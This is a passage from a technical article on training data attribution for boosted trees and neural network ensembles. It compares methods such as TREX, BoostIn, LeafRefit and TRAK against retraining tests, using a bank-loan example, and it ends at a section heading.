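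4. Divide the linear model's output into representer values, αᵢ times the similarity.
5. Subtract a loan's representer value from the output and record how much the loss rises.

TREX therefore explains a linear model that stands in for the ensemble. This model uses the bank's splits but learns its own weights, so its own errors determine each αᵢ, not the ensemble's. The last step also treats a training point's share as the effect of removing that point. In the earlier example, this overstated the effect sixfold for one of the three training points.

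Sui and colleagues left RPS-ℓ2 out of their comparison on trees partly because, they said, a penalised refit is incompatible with tree ensembles. TREX weakens that reason because it performs such a refit on the leaves, with the splits frozen as the embeddings are in a network.

TreeSim doesn't use a second model. It scores each past loan by its tree-kernel similarity to the applicant, with a plus sign if the loan has the label being explained and a minus sign if not. In the four-loan example, the similarities are 0.25, 0.36, 0.11 and 0.11. Loan 1 ranks second, although removing it from the boosted ensemble changes the output least. TreeSim uses the real ensemble's splits but ignores its leaf values, so a late tree that barely affects the output counts as much as an early one with leaves of the same size.

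Scores from these methods can disagree because they measure different things. Geertsema and Lu compared them on 20 regression datasets with the exact change in a prediction when one training label changes and the splits stay fixed. The average correlation was 0.28 for BoostIn and 0.67 for TREX, while AXIL's weights equal this change by construction. BoostIn's low correlation does not show that it is wrong, because its scores depend on how badly the trees fit each training point, and that fit does not affect how a prediction responds to a label when the splits are fixed.

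### RPS-LJE on credit records

Sui and colleagues' method, RPS-LJE, requires a model that computes an embedding and then applies a linear step. They count XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, among such models. They tested the method on a single tabular dataset, German Credit, which rates borrowers as high or low risk. For three borrowers, they compared the top three training examples from RPS-LJE with those from the influence function, and judged the lists by eye.

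The two lists shared three of nine borrowers, a much lower proportion than for the image network. For a low-risk borrower, RPS-LJE returned three low-risk borrowers and the influence function returned three high-risk ones. Sui and colleagues favour RPS-LJE because its examples resemble the borrower more closely. For example, the status of the checking account matched in all nine. But a nearest-neighbour search could also find similar borrowers, and Sui and colleagues again did not test the lists by retraining.

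It is also unclear what the method explained, because the paper does not define the embedding for XGBoost. The instructions that Sui and colleagues published with their code list scripts for the XGBoost model and its explanations but do not describe the embedding either. There are two natural candidates:

- **One entry per leaf.** The recipe in scikit-learn's *Feature transformations with ensembles of trees* sets the entry to 1 for each leaf that an input reaches and to 0 for the rest. If the linear weights are the leaf values, the linear step reproduces the ensemble's sum.
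- **One entry per tree.** In Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, the entry is the value of the leaf that the input reaches, and every linear weight is 1.

With one entry per leaf, the Hessian has no inverse. Raising all the leaf values of one tree by 0.1 and lowering all those of another by 0.1 leaves every output unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction. RPS-LJE would need damping to work. One entry per tree gives a much smaller Hessian, which is more likely to have an inverse.

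Neither choice satisfies the method's main assumption, that the average gradient at the trained weights is close to zero. Boosting fits each tree once, shrinks its contribution and never updates it. After training in the four-loan example, loans 1 and 2 still have residuals of 0.06 and 0.15. Raising the value of their leaf in the first tree or giving that tree a weight above 1 would lower the loss further. As with a network stopped early, the shares then describe a refitted linear model instead of the one in use. RPS-LJE on XGBoost is therefore closer to explaining a stand-in model, as TREX does, than its derivation suggests.

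This may be why the two methods disagreed much more here than on images. Unless one list is reversed, their rankings can differ only because of the ascent step, which probably barely changed the image network's weights. The gradient is larger on boosted trees, and the inverse Hessian magnifies small differences in directions where the loss is almost flat.

A reversed list could also have contributed to the difference between the methods. Eight of the nine borrowers that the influence function returned were high-risk, including all three for the low-risk borrower. The influence function's score changes sign with the label being explained, so a program that ranked the raw scores without correcting for this would list the strongest opponents of one class as its supporters. High-risk borrowers may also have been returned more often because they had larger errors. Running both methods at the same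 weights, with the same damping and sign convention, would show whether any real difference remains.

### Comparing two borrowers exactly

Luzio uses the leaf values to compare cases, not to trace influence. Subtracting one borrower's vector of leaf values from another's gives zero for every tree in which they share a leaf, so the trees in which they fall in different leaves account for the entire difference between their scores. Luzio assigns each of those trees to the feature used in the split that first separates the two borrowers.

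In one example, a model gave a rejected applicant for a home-equity loan an approval score of 0.151 and an accepted borrower 0.733. Before the sigmoid, their scores differed by 2.734. Of that gap, 2.260 came from 75 trees that first separated the two by the share of their revolving credit they were using. Across 2,060 such comparisons, the trees' contributions added up to the model's gap to within rounding error. An auditor could check the addition without access to the model.

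This doesn't require assuming that the tree structure stays fixed, because nothing is removed or refitted. But it gives no evidence that the accepted borrower influenced the decision. Luzio selects comparison cases from the training set, but the subtraction also works for a borrower the model has never seen. When Luzio replaced the selected borrower with an arbitrary accepted one and changed the rejected applicant's features to match, the model still approved at least 96.5% of the altered applications.

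## Do tree-ensemble explanations predict what retraining does?

An auditor who can rerun the bank's training program can test a list of past loans instead of judging it by eye. The auditor deletes the loans that a method ranks highest, retrains the ensemble, and measures how far the applicant's prediction moves. Brophy and colleagues ran this check on 22 tabular data sets, ranging from 768 buildings to 250,000 tweets. Fourteen were for classification and eight for regression. On each data set, they trained boosted trees with XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and scikit-learn.

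The evaluation covers eight methods. Six rely on the fixed-structure assumption: LeafRefit, LeafInfluence, its SinglePoint shortcut, BoostIn, TREX and TreeSim. The other two, exact leave-one-out and SubSample, retrain the ensemble. SubSample is Feldman and Zhang's comparison of models trained on random subsets. LeafRefit and LeafInfluence were too slow for nine data sets, so the main comparison uses the other 13, the largest of which has 30,000 rows.

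### Deleting the supporters of one prediction

In the central test, each method ranks the training points for a single test input, from the strongest supporter of the correct output to the strongest opponent. The researchers deleted the highest-ranked 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% of the training set, retrained from scratch each time, and measured how much the loss on that input rose. For the bank, this would mean deleting 10 to 200 of its 10,000 loans. They did this for 100 inputs per data set and averaged each method's rank among the methods over deletion sizes, libraries and data sets.

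LeafRefit had the best average rank, followed by BoostIn and LeafInfluence, which were close to each other. But BoostIn produced a slightly larger rise in loss than any other method, so the order among the best few matters little. SubSample also did well on the smaller data sets, but less well when the comparison included the larger ones. Every method beat random deletion, but exact leave-one-out did so only marginally.

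### Changing labels instead of deleting points

In a second test, Brophy and colleagues kept the top-ranked points but changed their labels. For two-class problems, the new label was the opposite of the model's prediction for the test input. LeafRefit ranked highest again, and TREX and TreeSim, which rely on leaf similarity, also ranked highly. BoostIn ranked lower, although it raised the loss about as much as LeafInfluence and TreeSim.

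The algebra suggests why similarity works fairly well for predicting the effect of relabeling a loan. That effect is roughly the effect of removing the loan with its old label minus the effect of removing it with its new one. Under the bank's loss, the gradient is p − y, so changing y from 1 to 0 raises it by 1, however well the trees fit the loan. In BoostIn's formula the other label-free terms cancel, and the result depends only on which leaves the loan shares with the applicant and how strongly those leaves respond. Relabeling a well-fitted loan can therefore change the applicant's prediction a lot, even if deleting it would barely change the prediction. TreeSim may be good enough for an applicant who asks whether she would have got the loan if similar borrowers had repaid.

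### Groups of inputs

Two further tests measured the model's overall performance. Brophy and colleagues added up each training point's scores over a tenth of the test set, deleted up to half of the training data in steps of 5%, and measured the loss on the remaining test cases. Deletions chosen by BoostIn raised the loss 2.2 times as much as random deletions, and those chosen by SinglePoint raised it 1.7 times as much. LeafRefit, which had done best on single inputs, did clearly worse than either. When the researchers put wrong labels on the top-ranked points instead of deleting them, BoostIn did the most damage. The fifth test was the search for flipped labels, in which BoostIn did barely better than sorting the training points by loss.

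Deleting training points to improve one prediction can make others worse. Sharchilev and colleagues flipped 3,500 to 4,000 labels in each of three data sets and picked the 50 test cases whose loss rose most. For each case, they removed the training points that their methods scored as most harmful, 50 at a time. The rougher approximations improved the prediction for the chosen case about as much as the fuller calculations did, but on two of the three data sets they made predictions across the whole test set worse.

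### Running times

Brophy and colleagues also measured how long each method took, including set-up, to score every training point for one test input without parallel computing. The table shows their results for two credit data sets, averaged over the four libraries.

| Method | German Credit, 1,000 borrowers (seconds) | Taiwanese credit cards, 30,000 clients (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSim | 0.005 | 0.07 |
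| BoostIn | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| TREX | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| SubSample | 101 | 449 |
| Exact leave-one-out | 21 | 3,250 |
| LeafInfluence | 48 | 33,430 |
| LeafRefit | 70 | 35,359 |

BoostIn is often described as four orders of magnitude faster than LeafInfluence, which is a fair middle figure. Across the 13 data sets, it was about 1,300 to 158,000 times faster, and the speedup tended to be greater on larger data sets.

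LeafInfluence was also 2 to 21 times slower than retraining the ensemble once for every training point, which defeats the purpose of approximating retraining. Sharchilev and colleagues said their methods run much faster than retraining, but the timings they describe compare versions of those methods with one another.

These figures are for a single input, which puts the slow methods at a disadvantage because most of their time goes into set-up that can be reused for other inputs. Once the bank has trained and stored one ensemble for each deleted loan, it can quickly find the leave-one-out effects for the next applicant.

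### Why deleting two points can do less than deleting one

The study's most instructive result is that exact leave-one-out performed poorly even though it makes no approximations. To find out why, Brophy and colleagues used LightGBM and deleted each method's top-ranked points one at a time. Deleting leave-one-out's top point raised the loss more than deleting any other method's, as it must if leave-one-out measures single deletions exactly. But on average, deleting its top two points raised the loss less than deleting the top one alone, and further deletions raised it little further.

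This happens because of how training chooses splits. At each node, it picks the test that most improves the fit, but the second-best test may be nearly as good. Suppose that in each of two trees, a test on debts beats a test on income by a margin of 3. For simplicity, we ignore the first tree's effect on the second. Suppose also that two past loans affect these margins as follows:

| Training data | Margin in tree 1 | Margin in tree 2 | Splits that change |
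|---|---|---|---|
| All loans | 3 | 3 | None |
| Without loan 1 | −2 | 7 | Tree 1 |
| Without loan 2 | 7 | −2 | Tree 2 |
| Without both | 2 | 2 | None |

Deleting either loan alone changes a split, so both may rank near the top of the leave-one-out list, but deleting both changes neither split. Loans can also change a split only when deleted together. If a split's margin were 12 and deleting any one of three loans lowered it by 5, the split would survive the loss of one loan but not of all three. Leave-one-out would show no effect on that split for any of them.

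Deleting a single training point can change the trees. On census records, Brophy and colleagues counted how many trees put each training point in the same leaf as a test input, and these counts shifted after one deletion. Sharchilev and colleagues had earlier used the same census data to measure how much such shifts matter. They separated training points by whether deleting them changed any split, then compared LeafRefit's ranking of each group with the exact leave-one-out ranking. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement at the top of the list, LeafRefit scored 1.00 for the points that left the splits alone and 0.10 for those that changed them.

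LeafRefit estimates leave-one-out very badly for many points, yet it chooses better sets of loans to delete. The only difference between the two methods is that LeafRefit keeps the splits fixed. It favours loans that repeatedly share leaves with the applicant, and their effects on the leaf values tend to have the same sign and add up. By contrast, the top of a leave-one-out list probably contains many loans whose individual removal changes which of two nearly tied splits the tree chooses, and deleting a few of these loans changes which splits are nearly tied.

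### Interactions without any splits

Changing splits are not the only possible cause, since exact single-point effects can fail to add up even in linear regression, which has no splits. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves this and describes two ways in which a ranking by exact leave-one-out effects can miss the most influential set.

The first is amplification. If the data contain c copies of a point, each with leverage h, removing all the copies has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. If each copy of the defaulted loan that a clerk entered three times had a leverage of 0.3, removing all three would have 21 times the effect of removing one. The second is cancellation, in which removing the two top-ranked points has less effect than removing one of them. Brophy and colleagues saw this pattern in trees.

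One remedy is to delete the top point, refit the model, and rank the remaining points again before choosing the next. Hu and colleagues found that this beat a fixed ranking at every set size they tried, for linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network. Ranking again can correct cancellation but not amplification, because a wrong first choice stays in the set. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives an exact method for finding the most influential set in models, including linear regression, where the effect of deleting a set has a particular algebraic form. The best sets it finds are often not nested, so the best pair may not contain the best single point. When they are not nested, no single ranking can be right for every set size.

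Brophy and colleagues found that, on boosted trees, re-ranking improved every method except random choice. Leave-one-out still levelled off, and BoostIn and LeafRefit overtook it. All three methods now accounted for the points already deleted, so ordinary interactions cannot explain the remaining gap. The likely cause is the sensitivity of the splits.

### What leave-one-out is a standard for

Researchers regularly call leave-one-out the gold standard for influence, and it is when the question is about removing a single training point. If one borrower asks the bank to erase her record, the exact leave-one-out effect is the resulting change in the next applicant's score, including the effect of any change in the splits. A list of loans sorted by leave-one-out effect is a poor answer to a refused applicant who asks which twenty past loans led to her refusal, because she is asking about a set.

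This affects how people grade other methods. In the study by Brophy and colleagues, leave-one-out scores correlated weakly with those of every other method. A researcher who treated them as the right answers would have graded BoostIn and LeafRefit poorly, even though both choose far more effective sets. Testing on sets is also biased. Hu and colleagues point out that the linear datamodeling score relies on the assumption that effects add up, so a method may score well because it fits that assumption.

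Brophy and colleagues conclude that the fixed-structure assumption gives better estimates for groups, but their results for SubSample suggest a slightly different reading. SubSample lets the splits change freely but averages over thousands of ensembles, and it did much better than leave-one-out on the smaller data sets. Leave-one-out may therefore do poorly because it relies on one retrained ensemble per point, so the effect of an accidental change of split is not averaged out. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* reports something similar for a small neural network, where the accidental variation comes from random starting weights and data order. Estimated and actual leave-one-out effects had a correlation close to zero for individual runs, but the averages over very many runs showed a real shift.

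### A later test, and what remains untested

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole study. The closest is a test that Geertsema and Lu added to a 2026 version of their paper, using only LightGBM on 20 regression data sets. For up to 100 inputs per data set, they deleted the same percentages of training points as Brophy and colleagues, retrained, and recorded the absolute change in the prediction. The table gives the average change for four of the data sets, each in the units of its target.

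| Data set | AXIL | BoostIn | TREX | LeafInfluence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 3.84 | 3.27 | 3.39 | 2.55 | 0.85 |
| Titanic | 13.99 | 7.16 | 9.75 | 6.28 | 1.33 |
| Diabetes | 22.0 | 22.9 | 18.7 | 19.2 | 10.8 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

The training points BoostIn chose moved the prediction 2 to 7.5 times as far as random ones, depending on the data set. AXIL was best or statistically tied for best on 18 of the 20 data sets, although its weights measure sensitivity to labels, not the effect of removal. LeafInfluence, which had done about as well as BoostIn in the earlier study, came last of the four methods on 11 of the 14 data sets where it was fast enough to run.

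This reversal may arise partly because Geertsema and Lu ranked points by the size of their scores and ignored the sign. Suppose a leaf holds the labels 2, 4, 6 and 8. Deleting the 2 raises the leaf's average from 5 to 6 and deleting the 8 lowers it to 4, but deleting both leaves it at 5. BoostIn and LeafInfluence give the 2 and the 8 large scores with opposite signs, so deleting the points with the largest scores in either direction tends to remove both, and their effects cancel. AXIL gives all four points the same weight, so it avoids this problem.

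Averaging the four rows would hide how much the results vary by data set. BoostIn beat AXIL on energy efficiency but moved the Titanic predictions only half as far as AXIL did. The average ranks of Brophy and colleagues also pool data sets, as well as libraries, whose results sometimes differ. TreeSim, for instance, did better on XGBoost and CatBoost than on the other two libraries.

Neither study tested random forests or included RPS-LJE. The largest data set in the retraining tests had 250,000 rows in Brophy and colleagues' study and 10,000 in Geertsema and Lu's. Newer work on forests still assumes fixed splits. *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (2025) extends forests to data about connected individuals and derives a quick formula for leave-one-out effects. The formula holds the trees' features constant, so it cannot account for changes in the splits.

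Instead of relying on an average, the bank's auditor can delete the loans on the applicant's list, retrain the bank's own ensemble, and check whether it still rejects her application. This should be quick, because dividing the leave-one-out time for the Taiwanese data by the number of training points gives well under a second per retraining.

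## What changes when the ensemble is made of neural networks?

Suppose the bank replaces its boosted trees with a deep ensemble of five neural networks, all trained on the same 10,000 loans. An auditor can score the past loans for each network and average each loan's five scores to explain the model the bank uses. Researchers also average scores when the model in use is a single network, training several more like it only to get a steadier explanation. Those extra networks had no part in the decision. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), a major lesson of recent work is that researchers should separate the quantity they want from the method they use to estimate it. The two are easy to confuse with averaging, because the arithmetic is the same whether or not the extra networks are part of the model in use.

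### Dividing an averaged logit

If the ensemble averages its members' logits, representer values carry over easily. Join the embeddings of the M members end to end into one long vector. Join their last-layer weights in the same way, after dividing them by M. The dot product of the two long vectors is the average logit:

f(x) = (1/M) Σₘ θₘᵀφₘ(x).

Each member's logit is a sum of shares from past loans, so a loan's share of the average logit is the average of its shares in the members. The members train separately, so the influence function's estimate of how removing a loan would change the average logit is also the average of the members' estimates.

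This works only if the auditor refits each member's last layer separately, because a single layer refitted on the joined embeddings would be a different model. Suppose one member gives a repaid loan a default probability of 0.90 and another gives it 0.10. With 2λn = 20, the loan's weights in the two members are −0.045 and −0.005. If the dot products between the loan's and the applicant's embeddings are 0.2 and 1.8, the loan's share is −0.009 in each member, and so is the average. A jointly refitted layer has only one weight per loan. If that layer gave the loan a default probability of 0.50, the weight would be −0.025 and the share −0.025 × (0.2 + 1.8) = −0.05.

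This conclusion comes from algebra, and Sui and colleagues did not test it. By "ensemble" they mean XGBoost, and they did not run RPS-LJE on an ensemble of networks. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, compared explanations of network ensembles, but those explanations score input features rather than training points. On the German Credit data, individual networks with similar accuracy agreed, on average, on fewer than two of the five most important features. Ensembling doubled the agreement on the paper's main measures. Lists of training points may not improve as much, because they depend on how each network fitted the past loans as well as on how it treats the applicant.

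### When the ensemble averages probabilities

Deep ensembles normally average probabilities, so dividing the average logit into shares does not explain the ensemble's prediction. Suppose two members give the applicant logits of 4 and −1 for "will default". The average logit is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82, but the members' probabilities are 0.98 and 0.27, which average to 0.63. Shares that add up to 1.5 therefore explain a more confident refusal than the one the bank issued.

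Explanations of the average logit may even explain the wrong decision if the ensemble averages probabilities. Suppose three members give logits of 6, −1 and −1.5 for default. The average logit corresponds to a default probability of 0.76, while the average probability is 0.48. With a cutoff of 0.5, the bank would approve the loan, but the auditor would be explaining a refusal.

The effects of removal still average correctly if the auditor measures them as changes in probability. A small change in a member's logit changes its probability by about p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.018 for the member with a logit of 4 and 0.197 for the member with a logit of −1, so the same small change in logit changes the less confident member's probability 11 times as much.

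One can force an exact division of the average probability by multiplying each member's shares by (p − 0.5)/logit, which makes them add up to p − 0.5, and then averaging the results across members. But 0.5 is an arbitrary starting point, and the bank's overall default rate would be just as reasonable. Showing each member's probability next to its own shares is more informative.

### Loans that disappear from the average

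Averaging can also hide a loan that matters to almost every member. Here are the shares of three past loans in an ensemble of five networks that averages logits:

| Past loan | Shares in the five members | Average share | Average size, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 0.30, −0.28, 0.25, −0.27, 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.224 |
| Car | 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Shop | 0.40, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

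The farm loan has by far the largest typical share but the smallest average share. The average correctly reflects that the farm loan contributes almost nothing to the ensemble's logit, because its shares in the five networks nearly cancel. If the bank dropped the second network, however, the farm loan's average share would rise from 0.004 to 0.075. The shop loan ranks first by average share because of one network, and its share is negligible in the other four.

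For each loan, the auditor should therefore report the average share, the number of members in which the loan supports the refusal, the number in which it opposes the refusal, and how widely its shares vary. A separate list of loans with large shares that differ in sign between members would include the farm loan again.

If the ensemble averages probabilities, opposite effects on the members' logits may not cancel. In the earlier example, the members had logits of 4 and −1. Suppose removing a loan lowers the first logit by 0.30 and raises the second by 0.28. The average logit falls by 0.01, so judged by that average, the loan slightly supported the refusal. But the average probability of default rises from 0.625 to 0.652, so the loan had counted against the refusal.

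Members can also disagree about the decision itself. Black and colleagues' selective ensembles give an answer only if a statistical test finds a clear majority, and otherwise abstain. With ten networks and a 5% threshold, at least nine must agree, and in most experiments ensembles of this size abstained on 1–5% of inputs. Five networks could never pass at that threshold, even if they all agreed, because five random votes are unanimous about 6% of the time. When the bank's members are split over an applicant, the auditor should say so before presenting any list of loans.

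### How much the random seed matters

A random seed fixes the random parts of training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested how much influence scores depend on the seed. For each of 200 test examples, they scored the whole training set with networks trained from four different seeds and compared the scores for all six pairs of networks. They did the same for different data orders and batch sizes.

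In *Make Every Example Count* (2023), the influence function's top 10% of training examples overlapped by at most 33% between training runs, and the rank correlation of the scores stayed below 0.07. Two random lists of that length would overlap by 10% on average. So two auditors who trained the same network on the same loans could give the applicant largely different lists.

Self-influence is much steadier. *Make Every Example Count* compared pairs of training runs that differed in seed, data order and batch size. The 10% of examples with the highest self-influence overlapped by 78–88% for a question-answering model and by 41–65% for a translation model. Rank correlations were between 0.73 and 0.95. The models and tasks differ from those of K and Søgaard, but the gap is large, and the way self-influence is determined may explain it. Self-influence depends on how unusual an example is and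 how badly the model fits it, and both may be similar across networks. The influence of a past loan on the decision about an applicant also depends on how each network relates the two cases, so networks with similar self-influence rankings can still differ in which past loans led to a refusal.

Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treat each score as a random variable that takes a new value with every training run. They found that the variation caused by random starting parameters and batches often outweighs the influence of a single training example. Pairs of training and test examples with a consistent influence are rare, and the researchers recommend trusting scores only for those pairs. In the table above, the car loan comes closest to that standard, although its share is tiny. Even a consistent score can be wrong,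 however, because the estimated effects had a different distribution from the effects of actual retraining.

### The linear datamodeling score

Averaging over networks should reduce this chance variation. To measure whether it makes scores more accurate, researchers usually use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced. It takes four steps:

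1. Draw random subsets of the training set, for example 100 subsets that each contain half of it.
2. Train new networks on each subset and record their average output for a test input.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over many test inputs.

Suppose four loans have scores of 3, 1, −1 and −2. Adding the scores within the subsets {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {3, 4} gives predictions of 4, 2, −1 and −3. If the retrained networks give logits of 1.9, 0.4, 0.6 and −0.8, only the middle two are out of order, and the LDS is 0.8. Because the LDS uses only ranks, multiplying every score by ten would not change it, so it does not reflect the inflation that a weak penalty causes in representer values.

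### What TRAK gains from averaging

TRAK approximates each network by a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters. It shortens these gradients to a few thousand numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves their dot products. It then scores training example i by

(1 − pᵢ) · g(x)ᵀ(GᵀG)⁻¹g(xᵢ),

where g is the shortened gradient, G stacks the gradients of all training examples, and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the example's correct label. This is close to an influence function. Finally, TRAK averages over networks that each trained on a random half of the data, and sets small scores to zero.

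On CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, the LDS was 0.096 with one network and about 0.5 with 100. A version that used only the last layer scored 0.006 with one network and 0.198 with 100. Park and colleagues note that this version is almost the same as an influence function. The result is a reason for caution about explaining a single network through its last layer, as RPS-ℓ2 and RPS-LJE do, though Park and colleagues tested neither method here.

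The averaging method also matters. TRAK averages the errors 1 − pᵢ and the remaining factor separately, then multiplies the two averages. This gave an LDS of 0.499, compared with 0.416 for averaging complete scores. When Park and colleagues averaged the networks' kernels first, which is equivalent to concatenating their gradients, the LDS fell to 0.120. They conclude that a collection of separate kernel models approximates the networks better than one model with a shared kernel, which supports scoring each member separately. But TRAK's best version is not an average of the members' scores, so the scores that best predict the effects of retraining need not divide the ensemble's output exactly among the training points.

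Part of the gain comes from the choice of target. Step 2 of the LDS averages the outputs of several new networks, five per subset in this study, so scores that describe average behaviour do better on the test. Park and colleagues average across networks because the training data cannot explain a difference between two networks trained on identical data.

### Cheaper ways to average

Training 100 networks to explain one takes a lot of compute. Park and colleagues found that 100 checkpoints saved during five training runs gave an LDS of 0.329 on CIFAR-10, close to the 0.355 from 100 separate runs.

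Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, made many variants of each trained network with dropout, which switches off random units. They computed TRAK scores for every variant and averaged them. The table gives the LDS for a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

| Scores averaged for each trained network | One network | Three networks | Five networks |
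|---|---|---|---|
| One score, no dropout | 0.122 | 0.217 | 0.275 |
| 25 random projections, no dropout | 0.217 | 0.351 | 0.413 |
| 25 dropout variants, each with its own projection | 0.316 | 0.458 | 0.502 |

One network with 25 dropout variants beat five ordinary networks. As the middle row shows, about half of the gain for a single network came from repeating TRAK's random projection, which does not change the network. Some of the instability therefore comes from the method rather than training, and an auditor can reduce that part without training anything.

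Deng and colleagues used LoRA on a model that generates piano music. LoRA trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. One base network with three add-ons did about as well as five separate networks. It reduced training time by 78%, scoring time by 61% and the number of stored parameters by 80%.

### Noise in the test

The retrained networks that serve as the right answers in the LDS also vary by chance. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how much this lowers the result. Let ν be the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and let R be the number of networks per subset. For an ordinary (Pearson) correlation,

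measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + ν/R).

They estimated ν at 3.43 for CIFAR-10, 0.39 for a language model trained on WikiText-2 and 0.19 for the question-answering dataset QNLI. Even a perfect method would therefore score only about 0.48 on CIFAR-10 with one network per subset, and 0.77 with five. On QNLI it would score 0.92 with one. Lower scores on photographs than on text may thus reflect training noise as much as the quality of the explanations.

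The remedy is to train at least two networks per subset, estimate the noise from the differences between them, and subtract it from the variance of the outputs. Vary and colleagues could reproduce the usual five-network LDS with one-half to one-fifth as many training runs.

They use a similar formula to predict the gain from averaging the scores themselves. If a single network's scores are almost entirely noise, the LDS should at first grow with the square root of the number of networks. The digit results of Deng and colleagues fit this well. From 0.122 for one network, the rule predicts 0.211 for three and 0.273 for five, and they measured 0.217 and 0.275. The growth must eventually level off, because averaging removes chance variation but not errors that every network's scores share. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, note that averaging over several training runs may increase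 accuracy, but for language models the accuracy before averaging is often low. In their test on GPT-2, a widely used influence-function method had an LDS of 0.257.

### What an averaged score describes

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* studies how removing an example changes the whole distribution of outputs across training runs, including its spread. Suppose every network trained on the bank's data gives the applicant a default probability of 0.6, but without one loan, half of the networks would give 0.3 and the other half 0.9. The loan has no influence on the average, which would still be 0.6, but without it her result would depend on the random seed.

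The paper demonstrates this on a small regression problem. Removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. On handwritten digits, the researchers used influence functions to find examples whose removal would make the output less variable with little change in its average, and retraining confirmed this. The method takes several trained networks, adds the estimated effect of removal to each one's output, and compares the spread before and after. The bank's auditor could do this with the five members, though five outputs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

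The standard LDS would miss such examples because it compares only averages. The paper therefore proposes versions of the score that also compare other features of the distribution.

An average over newly trained networks describes what the bank's training procedure typically produces, and it may match none of the networks. If a loan has a share of 0.5 in half of the runs and −0.3 in the other half, its average share is 0.1. The bank would then tell an applicant that the loan counted slightly towards her refusal, although in the network that refused her, the loan counted either heavily towards refusal or clearly against it. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) also distinguish predicting how a learning algorithm behaves on average from predicting how one specific model would have behaved. If the bank averages the logits of all five networks, the average of their shares does describe the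 model that made the decision. Training another five on the same loans could still produce a different list.

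## Do the scores describe this model, its training procedure or the data?

If five new networks trained on the same loans would give the applicant a different list, her list depends on more than the loans. It may reflect the data, the particular network that refused her, or the procedure by which the bank trains its networks. An auditor with enough access can test each possibility:

- Replace the bank's network with an untrained one, whose parameters are still random, and score the loans again. If their order hardly changes, the scores describe the data.
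- Retrain with new random seeds and compare networks that make almost the same predictions. If the scores change from one network to the next, they describe one particular model.
- Average the scores over many retrainings, then repeat this with a fresh batch of networks. If the two averages agree although single runs do not, the averages describe the training procedure.

The first two tests can mislead. A network's architecture makes it treat some inputs as more alike than others even before training, so scores that change little after the replacement may reflect the architecture as well as the data. Scores can also change between retrainings because the scoring method is noisy, as TRAK is when it draws new random projections. Scoring the same network twice would reveal this noise.

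### Scores from untrained networks

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, ran the first test on 14 measures of how relevant a training example is to a prediction. Nine compare raw inputs, last-layer embeddings or the outputs of all hidden layers, by distance, cosine or dot product. The other five use gradients of the loss. The researchers ranked the training examples for each test input with a trained model and again with a randomly initialised one. A measure passed if the two rankings were nearly uncorrelated.

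They added two tests of whether an explanation would convince a user. In the same-class test, the top-ranked training example had to belong to the class the model predicted. For the same-subclass test, they randomly merged a dataset's classes into two, so that cats and trucks might share a label, and trained a model on the merged labels. The top-ranked example then had to come from the same original class as the test input. According to Yolcu and colleagues, random scores would pass either test about 1/C of the time, where C is the number of equally common classes.

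The table gives the results for eight of the measures. The success rates are averages over image, text and tabular datasets.

| Measure | Untrained-model test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Cosine of last-layer embeddings | Passed | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Dot product of last-layer embeddings | Failed | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Cosine over all hidden layers | Failed | 0.87 | 0.74 |
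| Influence function | Passed | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| RelatIF | Passed | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 1.00 | 0.75 |

All five gradient measures passed the untrained-model test, as did the distance and the cosine between last-layer embeddings. Measures on raw inputs fail automatically because they do not involve the model. The dot product of last-layer embeddings, which RPS-ℓ2 uses as its similarity, also failed. Hanawa and colleagues did not test RPS-ℓ2 itself, whose weights αᵢ depend on the trained network.

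Passing the test shows only that a score depends on the model in some way. A list of training points shuffled according to the digits of the network's parameters would also pass. The Fisher kernel, which resembles the influence function but uses a different curvature matrix, passed but ranked an example of the right class first only 23% of the time.

A score that fails the test can still be useful. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, computed scores on randomly initialised models and compared them with the results of retraining on subsets of the data. TRAK, TracIn and the influence function all did better than chance, but representer values were close to random. For the language model GPT-2, TRAK scores computed before fine-tuning on the target text had a linear datamodeling score of 0.182, slightly above the 0.161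 of scores computed afterwards. The effect of removing an example evidently depends partly on the data and the architecture, and a method can capture that part without access to the trained model. But such scores give the applicant no information about how the bank's network differs from others of the same design.

### What the class tests reward

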